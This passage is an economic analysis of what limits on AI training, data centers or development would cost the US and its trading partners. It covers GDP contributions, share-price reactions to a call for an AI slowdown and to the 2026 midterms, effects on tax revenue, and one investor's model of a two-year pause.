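Other estimates count different kinds of spending as AI investment. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, includes research and development and compares the present boom with the dot-com years. AI's contribution can look small if only information processing equipment is counted. That category added 0.37 percentage points to growth in 2025 and 0.09 in 2024, according to FRED's *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026). By contrast, Knightley cites a calculation by Jason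 Furman of Harvard that technology investment and software supplied 92% of growth in the first half of 2025, when the rest of the economy was struggling.

| Estimate | Period | Imports subtracted? | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, cited by Knightley | First half of 2025 | No | 92% |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | No | 150% |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Yes | 28% |
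| Sacks | First quarter of 2026 | No | 75% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | No | 56% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Yes | 35% |
| Knightley, broad measure | Year to second quarter of 2026 | No | 50% |
| Knightley, strict measure | Year to second quarter of 2026 | No | 44% |
| Knightley, strict measure | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Yes | 36% |

AI clearly helped growth reach 4.3% in the third quarter, the latest on record. Wiseman (2026) reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that, by the first estimate, investment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in information processing equipment and 9.6% in software. But imports also rose faster than in the second quarter, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). GDP excludes imports, so much of the new equipment must not have added to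 growth. Consumers were also spending more, and when total growth is this high, the same number of percentage points from AI is a smaller share of it.

### What different limits would remove

These estimates measure only the change in AI spending, so a limit that cuts spending would reduce growth more than one that only stops it from rising. If AI investment rises from 4% to 5% of the previous year's GDP, it adds one percentage point to growth. Holding it at that level the following year would add nothing, while halving it would subtract 2.5 points before adjusting for imports.

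If AI investment fell, imports would fall too, which would offset part of the lost growth. Imports offset 38% of AI's gross contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2026 and 81% in the quarter before. If they offset the same shares of a fall in spending, halving AI investment would reduce growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Growth would take this hit only once, but the country would remain poorer than it would have been.

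A testing rule would reduce growth very little, because companies can keep buying chips and building data centers while somebody tests their latest model. If the rule led them to put off a tenth of that one-point increase, growth would be 0.1 points lower in the first year and could be higher later, when they caught up. The reduction would be larger if investors took the rule as a sign of stricter ones to come.

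A moratorium on building data centers would have a small direct effect on GDP because the buildings are a small part of the expense. Construction Owners, a trade publication, puts data-center construction at about $45 billion a year, or roughly 0.14% of US GDP, so stopping all of it would directly subtract about that much. The larger effect would come later. Companies could continue buying equipment for a while to fill finished buildings, but that spending would then decline for lack of space. Most of the direct loss would fall on American construction workers, and much of the later loss on foreign factories.

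The cost of a cap on training is the hardest to estimate because the national accounts record training and inference servers on the same line. If companies kept investing at their present rate to serve existing models, the cap would remove only the growth in AI investment. If half of the buildout depended on better models and companies canceled it, the result would be the halving described above. A cap would also free chips now used for training. Companies could use them for inference and would then need to buy fewer new ones, so even a rule that permits inference might reduce investment in it.

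### What the economy would do without the boom

Matthew Yglesias objects that subtracting AI's contribution from the growth rate does not show how fast the economy would have grown without AI. His objection applies to all of these figures, and Econbrowser likewise calls the calculation mechanical.

Gangnes, an economist at the University of Hawaii, concluded that the United States would not be in recession without AI, contrary to a popular claim. UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026) estimates that growth over the past year would have been between half a percentage point and just over one point lower without AI. This includes the extra shopping people did because their shares had gone up, so investment alone contributed less. Growth averaged about 2.3% over the four quarters to September 2026. If the same loss applied to that period, the economy would still have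 grown by between 1.2% and 1.8%.

Josh Bivens, chief economist of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, agrees that AI spending is not the only thing keeping the country out of a recession. In *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*, he writes that losing it would more likely put noticeable upward pressure on unemployment. Bivens thinks the best response to a sudden reversal would be the standard one for any recession, which is to support demand with public spending and lower interest rates. A government with those tools could use them to replace spending lost to an AI limit, instead of dropping the limit.

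How much growth the country would lose without AI investment depends on crowding out, the extent to which AI takes workers, materials and money from other investment. If half of the 0.73 points of growth from AI in early 2026 came at the expense of other projects, removing AI investment would have lowered growth by about 0.37 points once those projects went ahead.

There is some evidence that AI investment is displacing other spending. Knightley found that business investment outside technology fell year over year for six straight quarters up to the first quarter of 2026, and suspects that technology "cannibalised" it. Maleyev (2026), an economist at the accounting firm KPMG, argues that the cost of data centers and the power to run them is crowding out other spending and adding to inflation. Contractors also complain of worker shortages and expensive materials, though Construction Owners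 lists tariffs and immigration policy among the causes.

Associated Builders and Contractors' *Data Centers Hog Nonresidential Construction's Scarce Momentum* attributes much of the fall in private nonresidential construction to companies finishing chip factories they had started with subsidies from the CHIPS Act of 2022. Spending on factories for computers and electronics dropped more than 53% in two years. Data centers did not cause that drop, and without them construction would have fallen further.

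AI investment may also have crowded out housing. Rainey argues in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) that data centers displaced home building, which fell at a rate of 3.3% in the third quarter. Wiseman attributes the same fall to high mortgage rates. Both could be right if AI spending raises inflation and so keeps interest rates high, but nobody has measured how much of the mortgage rate is due to AI. AI spending probably crowds out some other investment, but by much less than the amount spent on AI.

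Even where other investment would replace AI investment, people who would lose from a limit are more likely to oppose it than people who would gain are to support it. A company that loses a data-center project knows what it has lost, but a family that could have afforded a new house with less AI investment doesn't know that it has a reason to support a limit.

Investment figures also leave out any benefits to the people who use AI. If AI makes workers more productive, a cap on training would eventually cost more than the lost construction and equipment. Soto and colleagues find good evidence of such gains in experiments on particular tasks, but no clear sign of them yet in economy-wide productivity. They note that gains from earlier technologies arrived years after the investment. For now, a cap would mostly prevent future gains rather than take away existing ones.

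### Jobs in data centers and exporters abroad

AI investment supports few jobs for its size. Building a data center requires many electricians and other tradespeople, but a finished one can run with a small permanent staff because most of its value is in machines. Companies that hired few people during the boom also have few to lay off when it ends. EconoTimes lists limited hiring by technology companies among the reasons Capital Economics expects a retreat in AI investment to do limited damage.

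Employers have cited AI in 112,713 announced job cuts, 24% of the total, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Knightley reports. The firm cautions that blaming AI for job cuts can please investors. Still, many workers hear about AI mainly as something that eliminates jobs, and few of them would be angered by a limit that threatened only the permanent staff of data centers. But a construction moratorium would immediately put identifiable people out of work.

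The import adjustment makes American dependence look smaller by assigning part of the cost to other countries. AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, according to a study by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed described in *The AI boom is single-handedly carrying the U.S. import market* (Bove, 2026). About half of the trade in these products was with Taiwan and Mexico. Imports of these products have grown 73% since 2023, while all other imports have grown only 3%.

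De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* that Taiwan's exports of servers, graphics cards and their parts to the United States were worth roughly 14% of its GDP in the second quarter of 2025. Taiwan imports some of the components, so the share of its own output at stake is smaller. Even so, no estimate net of imports puts the American economy's dependence on AI investment close to Taiwan's. South Korea is exposed because Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70% of the world's supply of the main type of memory chip, which AI systems need in large quantities. EconoTimes reports that Neil Shearing of Capital Economics expects a pullback in AI investment to hurt Taiwan and Korea more than the United States.

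Foreign factory workers can't vote in American elections, which lowers the political cost to Washington of limiting AI. But their being abroad makes an international limit politically harder, because a treaty like the one Peter Barnett proposes would need to track new AI chips with help from the governments whose economies depend most on selling them.

Washington has already exempted many AI-related imports from tariffs. At the end of 2025, about 69% of these imports were on at least one exemption list, and the effective tariff was 4.5% on AI-related goods, compared with 12.1% on everything else. Waugh found that most of the exemptions survived when the administration rebuilt its tariffs in early 2026. The lack of American suppliers is one explanation, but an administration strongly committed to tariffs still gave up some of them to support the AI buildout.

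### Whether voters notice

A contribution to GDP wins a government votes only if it changes something that voters care about. Days before the midterm elections, Mutikani (2026) reported in *AI-related investment, consumers likely boosted US economic growth in third quarter* that growth was expected to be strong in the third quarter of 2026, but consumer sentiment was worsening and President Trump's approval ratings were at a record low. Gus Faucher, chief economist at PNC Financial, said people were very upset about energy and food prices.

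Trump's ratings might have been even lower without AI investment, and one quarter's data can't rule this out. But buying imported servers can raise business investment without raising anyone's wages. If data centers add to inflation, some voters experience the boom mainly as higher prices.

Politicians do notice the growth figures. According to Rainey, Trump told reporters on the way to a rally that week that the country was "doing unbelievably well". A president who believes that growth figures win elections has a reason to protect AI investment, even when voters give him no credit for it.

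## Share prices, household wealth and tax revenue

Statisticians publish growth figures once a quarter and revise them for months, but share prices move within minutes of news. Share prices affect the retirement accounts of people who never read about GDP, as well as government tax revenue. An AI limit that lowered share prices could therefore hurt a government politically even if it barely reduced investment.

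### Who owns AI shares

In autumn 2025, analysts at the bank JPMorgan counted 30 AI-linked companies that together made up about 44% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) made up about a third. Neither figure measures how much of the market depends on AI, because Amazon would still deliver parcels and Apple would still sell phones if models stopped improving. But companies this large can pull down an index even when most of its shares are rising, as happened on September 14, 2026 (Choe, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, 2026).

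Most American families own shares, but the wealthiest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of all the shares that households hold. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, 58% of families held shares, either directly or through funds and retirement accounts. The figure was about 95% in the top tenth by income and about a third in the bottom half.

A fall in AI shares therefore causes very large losses for a few people and small losses for many. A saver with $20,000 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 lost about $880 on November 5, 2026, when the index fell 4.4%. Few people would change their vote over $880, but the people with large losses include many political donors.

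When share prices fall, the effect on a pension depends on its type. In a 401(k) or similar account, the worker bears the loss and can see it the same day. In a traditional pension, the employer has promised a fixed payment and must make up the loss, usually over many years. When the employer is a state or a city, taxpayers eventually pay, long after the politicians who adopted the limit have left office.

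### From share prices to spending

People tend to spend more when their shares go up and less when they go down, even if they don't sell any. Josh Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), works out what this wealth effect could do in EPI's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*. He starts from the price/earnings ratio, which is what investors pay for each dollar of a company's annual profit. It stood at about 40, higher than in 1929. If it fell to 30, slightly above its average for 1989 to 2019, and profits did not change, share prices would fall by a quarter. Households own about $40 trillion in shares, so they would lose about $10 trillion. A standard estimate is that each dollar of lost share wealth reduces spending by about two cents:

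$10 trillion × 0.02 = $200 billion, or about 0.65% of GDP.

Bivens thinks this loss would be a heavy drag on the economy but probably not enough to push a healthy one into recession. Relative to the economy, it would be about half as large as households' losses when house prices and then shares collapsed after 2006. A dollar of lost housing wealth also reduces spending two or three times as much as a dollar lost on shares. But he thinks the wealth effect supports the economy more than AI investment does, and is more fragile. Rounding up generously, he estimates that the two together add close to one percentage point to growth over a year. Losing both at once could come close to causing a recession.

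Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) reaches a similar number without assuming a crash. Household wealth grew 5% after inflation in 2025, and Bigot and Espic attribute about half of that year's 2% growth in consumption to that increase. If wealth stayed flat in 2026, consumption growth would be about one percentage point lower and GDP growth about two-thirds of a point lower. Wealth would stay flat if the S&P 500 fell 7% between June and December.

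The estimated damage from flat wealth matches that from a $10 trillion loss because the amounts involved are similar. Households were worth roughly $170 trillion at the start of 2025, so 5% growth was a gain of about $8.5 trillion. Econbrowser estimates the effect of not getting another gain of that size, while Bivens estimates the effect of losing a similar amount of existing wealth. If a country's wealth grew 5% one year and fell by $10 trillion the next, it would suffer both effects.

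An AI limit could therefore slow growth just by stopping share prices from rising. Shareholders would only miss out on a gain, but some shop or restaurant workers, most of whom own few or no shares, might lose their jobs.

Bivens's estimate leaves out defaults. In early 2026 he saw little sign that the AI buildout was financially fragile, because companies were paying for most of it out of profits. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was more worried. Her *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* to the Senate banking committee cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that AI companies worldwide would issue more than $500 billion of debt in 2026. Separate legal entities hold some of this debt, and it does not appear on the balance sheets of the technology companies that rent the data centers. AI companies also invest in and buy from one another,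 so if OpenAI could not pay for the computing it has ordered, several of its suppliers would be in trouble at once. Bivens's comparison with 2008 becomes less reassuring as the industry takes on more debt.

### How to tell what moved a share price

Share prices should fall when AI restraint becomes more likely, and economists test claims like this with an event study. They choose a short period around the news, estimate how a share would have moved on an ordinary day with the same overall market, and subtract that from what happened:

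abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its usual drift, which is close to zero for a single day. Suppose Nvidia's β is 1.7. On September 14 the S&P 500 fell 0.5% and Nvidia fell 3.4%. The market alone would account for a fall of about 0.8%, which leaves an abnormal return of −2.6%. Economists then compare this with the share's usual unexplained movements. If those have a standard deviation of 2%, a fall of 2.6% is nothing very unusual.

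The method works only if the news was a surprise and nothing else important happened at the same time. Applying it to AI companies adds another problem, because they are now a large part of the market whose movement the calculation subtracts. On November 5 Nvidia was down 9% during trading and the S&P 500 closed down 4.4%. With the same β, the calculation attributes 7.5 points of Nvidia's fall to the market, leaving only 1.5. But the market fell largely because AI shares did, so the calculation removes most of the effect it is supposed to measure. Comparing different kinds of AI company avoids some of this problem.

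### The days after Amodei's call

On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic boss Amodei calls for AI slowdown*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Markets were closed when the news came, so Monday's prices are a fairly good measure of how investors reacted.

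The indexes hardly moved, with the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite down 0.6%. Chip makers did much worse. Micron fell 5.3%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 10.7% in Tokyo, though Altman had also said that OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until 2027, which was bad news for SoftBank by itself.

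Shares in several of the companies that spend the most on AI rose during the morning, with Alphabet up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%, as Roytburg reported in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown might help these companies because, if models stopped improving so fast, they could stop building data centers and earn money from the ones they had. Amazon did something similar after the pandemic, when it cut back on new warehouses and its cash flow surged.

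Some software companies gained even more, including Intuit (5.5%) and Autodesk (7.8%), which had fallen earlier on fears that AI-powered competitors would take their business. This fits the theory of Colgan and colleagues that limits also protect some people's assets. Such companies could be useful allies for a government that wanted to limit AI, though a one-day gain is no evidence that they would lobby for limits.

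Other news that day makes the reaction hard to measure. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) lists an attack-related pipeline closure in Saudi Arabia, oil at more than $105 a barrel, high inflation and an 88% chance, according to market prices, that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week. The yield on ten-year government bonds briefly reached 5% for the first time in nearly three years. Higher interest rates hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future, including much of the AI industry. The Associated Press's *US stocks slip after oil prices and the bond market crank up* (2026) attributes a further fall in shares on Tuesday to oil prices and the bond market.

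By Thursday oil prices and bond yields had fallen, and U.S. stocks had their best day in six weeks (Associated Press' *U.S. stocks rally to their best day in 6 weeks* (2026)). Chip makers and other AI companies led the Nasdaq to a record the following Monday, nine days after Amodei's call (Associated Press' *Wall Street rallies after oil prices, bond yields ease* (2026)).

A share price reflects the loss a limit would cause multiplied by the chance that the limit will happen. If Nvidia would lose 34% of its value under a binding slowdown, and Amodei's call raised the chance of one by 10 percentage points, its shares should fall 3.4%. They should also fall 3.4% if the loss were 10% and the chance rose by 34 points. The price alone therefore doesn't show whether investors expect a slowdown to do little damage or think one is unlikely. Luria doubted that there was any slowdown to price in, since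 no company had announced a halt to training and President Trump had played down the need for government action over the weekend. It seems more plausible that investors saw a small chance of a large loss.

### The fall of November 5

The November fall was much larger. Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, and voters in several states backed restrictions on data centers. Two days later the Nasdaq dropped 5.5% and the S&P 500 had its worst day since April 2025, according to the Associated Press's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). The Magnificent Seven lost about $1 trillion in value, as Mollman reported in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (2026).

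Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) links the fall partly to fears that the election result would slow data-center construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the capacity companies were expected to add in the United States in 2028. Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology, expected companies to drop at least 10% of 800 to 1,000 planned AI data centers. In September Ives had played down talk of a slowdown. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in November he moved his forecast for the peak in AI spending growth from 2028 or 2029 to 2027. He still expected spending to exceed $1 trillion in 2027.

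The timing does not easily fit a purely political explanation. The election result was known on November 4, and the market had its best day in three months. Microsoft and Amazon gained while data-center companies fell, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends higher after Democrats win Congress; data centre stocks tumble* (2026). An event study would suggest that the election helped the market if it covered only November 4, and that it badly hurt the market if it covered only November 5. Investors may have needed a day to work out the consequences. They may have been prompted by a statement on November 4 from Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, that building in the United States was "going to be harder" and that every large cloud company was considering building abroad.

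AI shares were also falling before anyone voted. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) reports that in the last week of October, Alphabet's shares fell 13% in a day after its growth in search advertising slowed, Amazon reported a plunge in free cash flow, and Intel's shares fell 29% on their worst day on record. Higher interest rates had made it harder for smaller data-center companies to borrow. Shares in one of them, CoreWeave, had fallen by half or more in the month to November 5, according to Reuters, and less than half of that fall came in the two days after the election. Investors were already nervous about the industry, so the election might have done less damage to share prices in a calmer month.

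Choe, Roytburg, Reuters and the Associated Press give these figures for the two days:

| | September 14 | November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (close) | −0.5% | −4.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite (close) | −0.6% | −5.5% |
| South Korea's Kospi index (close) | −3.3% | −5.3% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% (close) | −9% (during trading) |
| AMD, a rival chip maker (during trading) | −5% to −6% | −15% |
| Amazon (during trading) | −1.6% | −2.5% |
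| Microsoft (during trading) | +1.6% | −2% |
| Alphabet (during trading) | almost +2% | −2% |

On both days, the companies that sell equipment for the buildout lost far more than the companies that buy it. Oil prices and general investor anxiety cannot easily explain that gap. Higher interest rates explain part of it for indebted companies such as CoreWeave, but less of it for Nvidia, which is very profitable. Investors probably expect restraint to hurt chip makers and specialist data-center companies most, while the largest technology companies can rely on their other businesses.

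November's larger fall might mean that investors fear limits on construction more than limits on training, or that they take elections more seriously than an essay by a chief executive. Nobody has yet announced a binding cap on training, so there is no price reaction to compare.

Share prices soon recovered part of the loss. The Nasdaq rose 1.1% the next day, after Trump defended data centers. By November 11 the S&P 500 was within 2.6% of its record, according to Associated Press' *AI stocks lead Wall Street rebound* (2026). But technology shares later fell again, and Xinhua reported that the Nasdaq closed at 24,187 on December 4, slightly below its level after the November 5 sell-off.

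Even a permanent loss of that size would have reduced consumer spending only slightly. If all $40 trillion of household shares had fallen by 4.4%, households would have lost about $1.8 trillion. If they cut spending by two cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by about $35 billion, or a little over 0.1% of GDP. A government that panicked over such a one-day fall would be responding more to headlines or donors than to the likely effect on the economy.

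### Taxes on gains and stock pay

Falling share prices reduce tax revenue in two main ways, the simpler of which is through stock pay. Technology companies pay many employees partly in shares, and employees owe income tax on the shares' value when they receive them, just as they do on wages. If an engineer receives 1,000 shares worth $180 each and pays state income tax at 10%, the state collects $18,000 on the shares. If the price falls by 30% before the engineer receives them, the state collects $12,600, even though the engineer has the same job and salary.

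Revenue from capital gains taxes falls even faster, because an investor owes tax only on the profit from a sale. Someone who bought a share at $100 and sells it at $180 has a taxable gain of $80. If the price drops 30% to $126, the gain is $26, about two-thirds less. Many investors also put off selling when prices are down. After the dot-com crash, federal revenue from capital gains taxes fell from about $127 billion in 2000 to $49 billion in 2002.

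California is especially exposed because it has many technology workers and taxes high incomes heavily. In November 2025 the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises lawmakers on the budget, attributed stronger income-tax collections largely to enthusiasm about AI and warned that the stock market might be overheated. It still projected a deficit of almost $18 billion for the 2026–27 budget year. Spending rules in the state constitution would direct nearly all the extra revenue to schools, reserves and debt, so it would do little to reduce the deficit.

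The federal government forecasts more cautiously. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for Congress, generally assumes that unusually high capital gains will gradually return toward their historical share of the economy. Its forecasts therefore already include some of the fall that a limit on AI might cause, although a sudden fall would still increase the deficit.

Much of the wealth in AI shares never produces this revenue. Pension funds and retirement accounts pay no tax when they sell, and heirs owe no federal income tax on gains that built up before the owner died.

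### Data centers and chip makers as taxpayers

Loudoun County, Virginia, outside Washington, has the world's largest cluster of data centers. Virginia's legislative audit commission reported in 2024 that data centers supplied about 31% of the county's revenue. Much of this comes from an annual tax on the computers inside them. The money helps pay for schools and keeps taxes on homes lower.

A ban on new data centers would leave existing ones in place, but tax revenue from their equipment would still fall unless companies kept replacing it. Suppose a county taxes equipment at 4% of its assessed value and assesses a server at 50% of its cost in the first year, falling to 10% in the fifth. Servers that cost $1 billion would bring in $20 million in the first year and $4 million in the fifth. A cap on training could have the same effect if companies responded by keeping old chips longer. Homeowners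 might then face higher taxes, even if they had never owned AI shares.

South Korea and Taiwan depend more on corporate tax from chip makers. South Korea's corporate tax receipts fell from about 80 trillion won in 2023 to 62.5 trillion won in 2024, mainly because companies had earned so little the year before. Samsung Electronics owed no corporate tax on its own operations for 2023 because they had lost money. One bad year in memory chips can quickly reduce a government's revenue, though AI limits did not cause this slump. Taiwan's tax revenue was well above forecasts during the AI boom, and in late 2025 the government used the surplus to pay every citizen NT$10,000 (a little over US$300). A limit on AI chips would make such payments harder to repeat, and voters might well notice.

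### Tax breaks that reduce what a limit would cost

Governments have given up a lot of the tax revenue that AI might have brought in. More than 30 American states exempt data-center equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption saved companies about $928 million in the 2023 budget year, according to the same legislative auditors. Virginia lost less than that, because some of these data centers would have gone to another state without the exemption. A state that exempts new servers from sales tax would lose little sales tax revenue if companies stopped buying them.

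In Virginia, the state bears most of the cost of the exemption, while counties such as Loudoun collect the property tax. A moratorium could therefore help the state budget slightly but damage county budgets, which gives state officials a fiscal reason to support it and county officials a reason to oppose it.

Federal tax law lowers the short-term cost of a limit in another way. In July 2025 Congress permanently restored a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment, including servers, in the year they buy it. A company that buys $1 billion of servers and pays tax at 21% saves $210 million in the first year, compared with $42 million if it spread the deduction evenly over five years. Congress's tax estimators estimate that the rule will cost about $363 billion over ten years across all industries.

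If an AI limit led profitable companies to buy fewer servers, they would have fewer deductions and pay more corporate tax for a while. This would offset part of the fall in taxes on capital gains and stock pay. It is mostly a timing effect, because the companies would also have less equipment to deduct in later years, and it would disappear if the limit also reduced their profits.

### Why states would react first

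Nearly every state has some form of balanced-budget rule, so when revenue falls short, states must cut spending, raise taxes or draw on reserves, often within months. The federal government can borrow, which gives it time to see whether share prices recover, although borrowing was expensive in 2026, with ten-year Treasury yields near 5% in September.

A downturn outside AI would make a state more protective of the revenue it gets from AI. Suppose a state collects $100 billion in taxes, $10 billion of it from technology workers' stock pay and capital gains. A recession elsewhere cuts the other $90 billion by 5%, leaving a $4.5 billion gap. If an AI limit then halves the $10 billion, the gap grows to $9.5 billion, and the governor can blame more than half of it on the limit. In an AI-led downturn, much of that $10 billion would already be gone before the limit took effect.

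States cannot lift a federal or international limit on AI, but their governors and members of Congress can press for its removal. States can also decline to adopt limits of their own. California is the most important case because it is home to many of the companies that AI rules would bind and relies heavily on their employees' taxes.

### Public stakes in AI companies

Some proposals would tie public budgets to AI much more directly. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders put forward a bill that would give the federal government 50% ownership of large AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) describes early talks between senior US officials and AI executives about companies voluntarily handing over some shares, with returns that could go to all American households.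 Altman first suggested this idea to Trump in early 2025. Trump said that if Americans shared in AI's success, "they're going to like it better."

If the government held $1 trillion of AI shares that paid a 2% dividend, it would receive $20 billion a year, enough to pay each household about $150. A limit that halved the dividend would reduce each household's payment by $75 a year, including for households that now own no shares. People would see this small loss as money taken from them, and opponents of the limit could put an exact figure on it. Companies that reinvest all their profits pay no dividend, so the government might have to sell shares to fund the payments, which would then depend on the share price as well.

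Sanders's bill would create a financial reason not to slow AI, but it would also let the government slow AI from inside the companies by blocking decisions that could harm Americans. The other proposal, payments without voting power, would create only the financial reason. David Sacks opposed the Sanders bill because he feared that government ownership would lead to surveillance and political control.

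Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. When oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 payment roughly in half to help close a budget gap. The cut was deeply unpopular, and Walker dropped his reelection campaign two years later. Other things hurt him too, including a three-way race, but few Alaskan politicians since then have considered the dividend easy to cut.

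## Models of a pause, a slowdown and an investment bust

No government has paused AI development, so estimates of what a pause would cost come from models. Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes about AI, built an unusually detailed one in May 2026. He wanted to protect his own money, about a third of which was in the memory-chip maker Micron, and to judge how strongly people would oppose a pause. Institutions such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have instead modeled a fall in AI investment that no government ordered.

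### A two-year pause starting in 2028

In McCluskey's scenario, job losses and alarming accidents persuade governments in late 2027 to treat AI as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. An international agency then restricts all data centers above a threshold, set at roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026. The model proceeds as follows:

1. Companies cut spending on training by 90%. This makes computing power cheaper, so customers buy more inference, which replaces some of the lost revenue.
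2. AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their unrestricted speed. The agency cannot perfectly separate dangerous research from harmless research, so other high-performance computing also slows by 15%.
3. In 2030 training resumes under moderate regulation, and progress continues at half the unrestricted speed.
4. Investors compare this future with one in which nobody limits AI and GDP growth climbs to 30% a year by 2040. McCluskey offers the 30% mainly as a guess at what markets will believe in 2028.
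5. AI companies borrow less, so interest rates in 2029 are about 7% instead of 11%. This helps other companies.
6. Investors overreact at first, partly because people who bought shares with borrowed money have to sell. Prices then recover somewhat.

The S&P 500 falls 27.8% at once and is still down 17.6% a year later:

| Group | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
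| Frontier labs | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| Chip makers | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Largest cloud and technology companies | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Companies outside AI | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| S&P 500 | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

Shareholders lose $20 trillion immediately. AI revenue falls only slightly, from $930 billion in 2027 to $911 billion in 2028, and then grows by a third. Without the pause, revenue in 2028 would have been $1.52 trillion, so customers mostly miss out on gains rather than taking a large actual loss as shareholders do.

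McCluskey then changed his assumptions one at a time to see which of them mattered:

| Assumption | Range he tried | Immediate fall in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's place in the economy | One technology among several, to the main source of growth | 22.5% to 31.8% |
| How much AI's value depends on new training runs | Low to high | 22.2% to 31.2% |
| Yearly growth in computing power | 40% to 80% | 24.1% to 30.8% |
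| Regulation after the pause | Weak to aggressive | 24.5% to 30.3% |
| Length of the pause | One year to four | 27.5% to 29.6% |

Making the pause four times as long adds only about two percentage points to the fall, because most of the lost revenue comes after the pause. In the main version of the model, AI companies lose about $1.8 trillion of revenue in 2028 and 2029 and about $540 trillion from 2030 to 2040, when regulation keeps progress at half speed. A government that wanted to calm investors would therefore gain little by shortening the pause and more by promising light regulation afterward, if investors believed the promise.

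AI's place in the economy matters much more. The S&P 500 falls 18.9% if AI is one technology among several and most of its value comes from existing models, and 35.9% if AI is the main source of growth and needs new training runs. A pause is therefore likely to become more expensive the longer governments wait.

McCluskey concludes that a moderately effective pause would create "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken it. This is his own judgment, since the model contains no voters, donors or legislators. He also expects strong pressure in the other direction from voters worried about their jobs, and says he cannot predict which side would win.

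### Problems with the model

The growth assumption is the most doubtful. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a number of economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain even double-digit growth, which would be unprecedented. Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to Shenk's *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). However, a model in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* projects that the world economy would grow 12% a year once AI has automated 40% of tasks, even with several cautious adjustments.

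None of McCluskey's tables varies the 30% assumption. If investors expected much less, AI share prices would reflect smaller future profits and would fall less in a pause. But McCluskey also assumes that share prices before the pause are not a bubble. If they were, the pause could make them fall further than the lost profits would justify.

The model implies that AI companies would lose about $840 trillion in value, more than eleven times the value of the whole S&P 500 in the scenario, which is a reason not to take its percentages literally. The 27.8% therefore cannot come directly from adding up lost profits and must depend heavily on other assumptions about how investors would react.

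The market falls of September and November 2026 suggest that the model overstates the losses of the largest technology companies. In the model, they lose about 60% as much as chip makers in percentage terms, but Microsoft lost only about a fifth as much as Nvidia in November and rose in September. If these companies lost only a fifth as much as chip makers, the S&P 500 would fall about 21%. Neither market fall followed a binding limit, though, and a real pause might frighten investors in other ways.

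The wealth effect connects the stock market to the economy, though a reader objected that McCluskey's analysis confuses the two. If households spend two cents less for each dollar of stock wealth they lose, the figure Josh Bivens uses, a 27.8% fall in share prices would reduce household spending by about $220 billion, or 0.7% of GDP, and a 17.6% fall would reduce it by about $140 billion.

The loss of investment would come on top of this. If training accounts for half of AI investment, a 90% cut in training would remove nearly half of the total. Halving AI investment would take 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points off growth after subtracting imports, so the combined loss might be 1.2 to 2.2 points. US growth averaged about 2.3% over the year to September 2026. A pause could therefore bring growth in an economy like today's close to zero for a year, unless lower interest rates or public spending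 offset the loss.

The same reader argued that money leaving AI would go to the next most promising investment. McCluskey's model allows for some of this, since companies outside AI recover almost completely within a year. But workers and equipment take longer to move than money. An investor can sell Nvidia shares and buy shares in a drug company within a minute, while an electrician may need months to find a new project, and a factory that makes AI chips may have no other use for its equipment. The objection is therefore strong over a four-year term of office but weak in the first few months, when pressure to lift the pause would be greatest.

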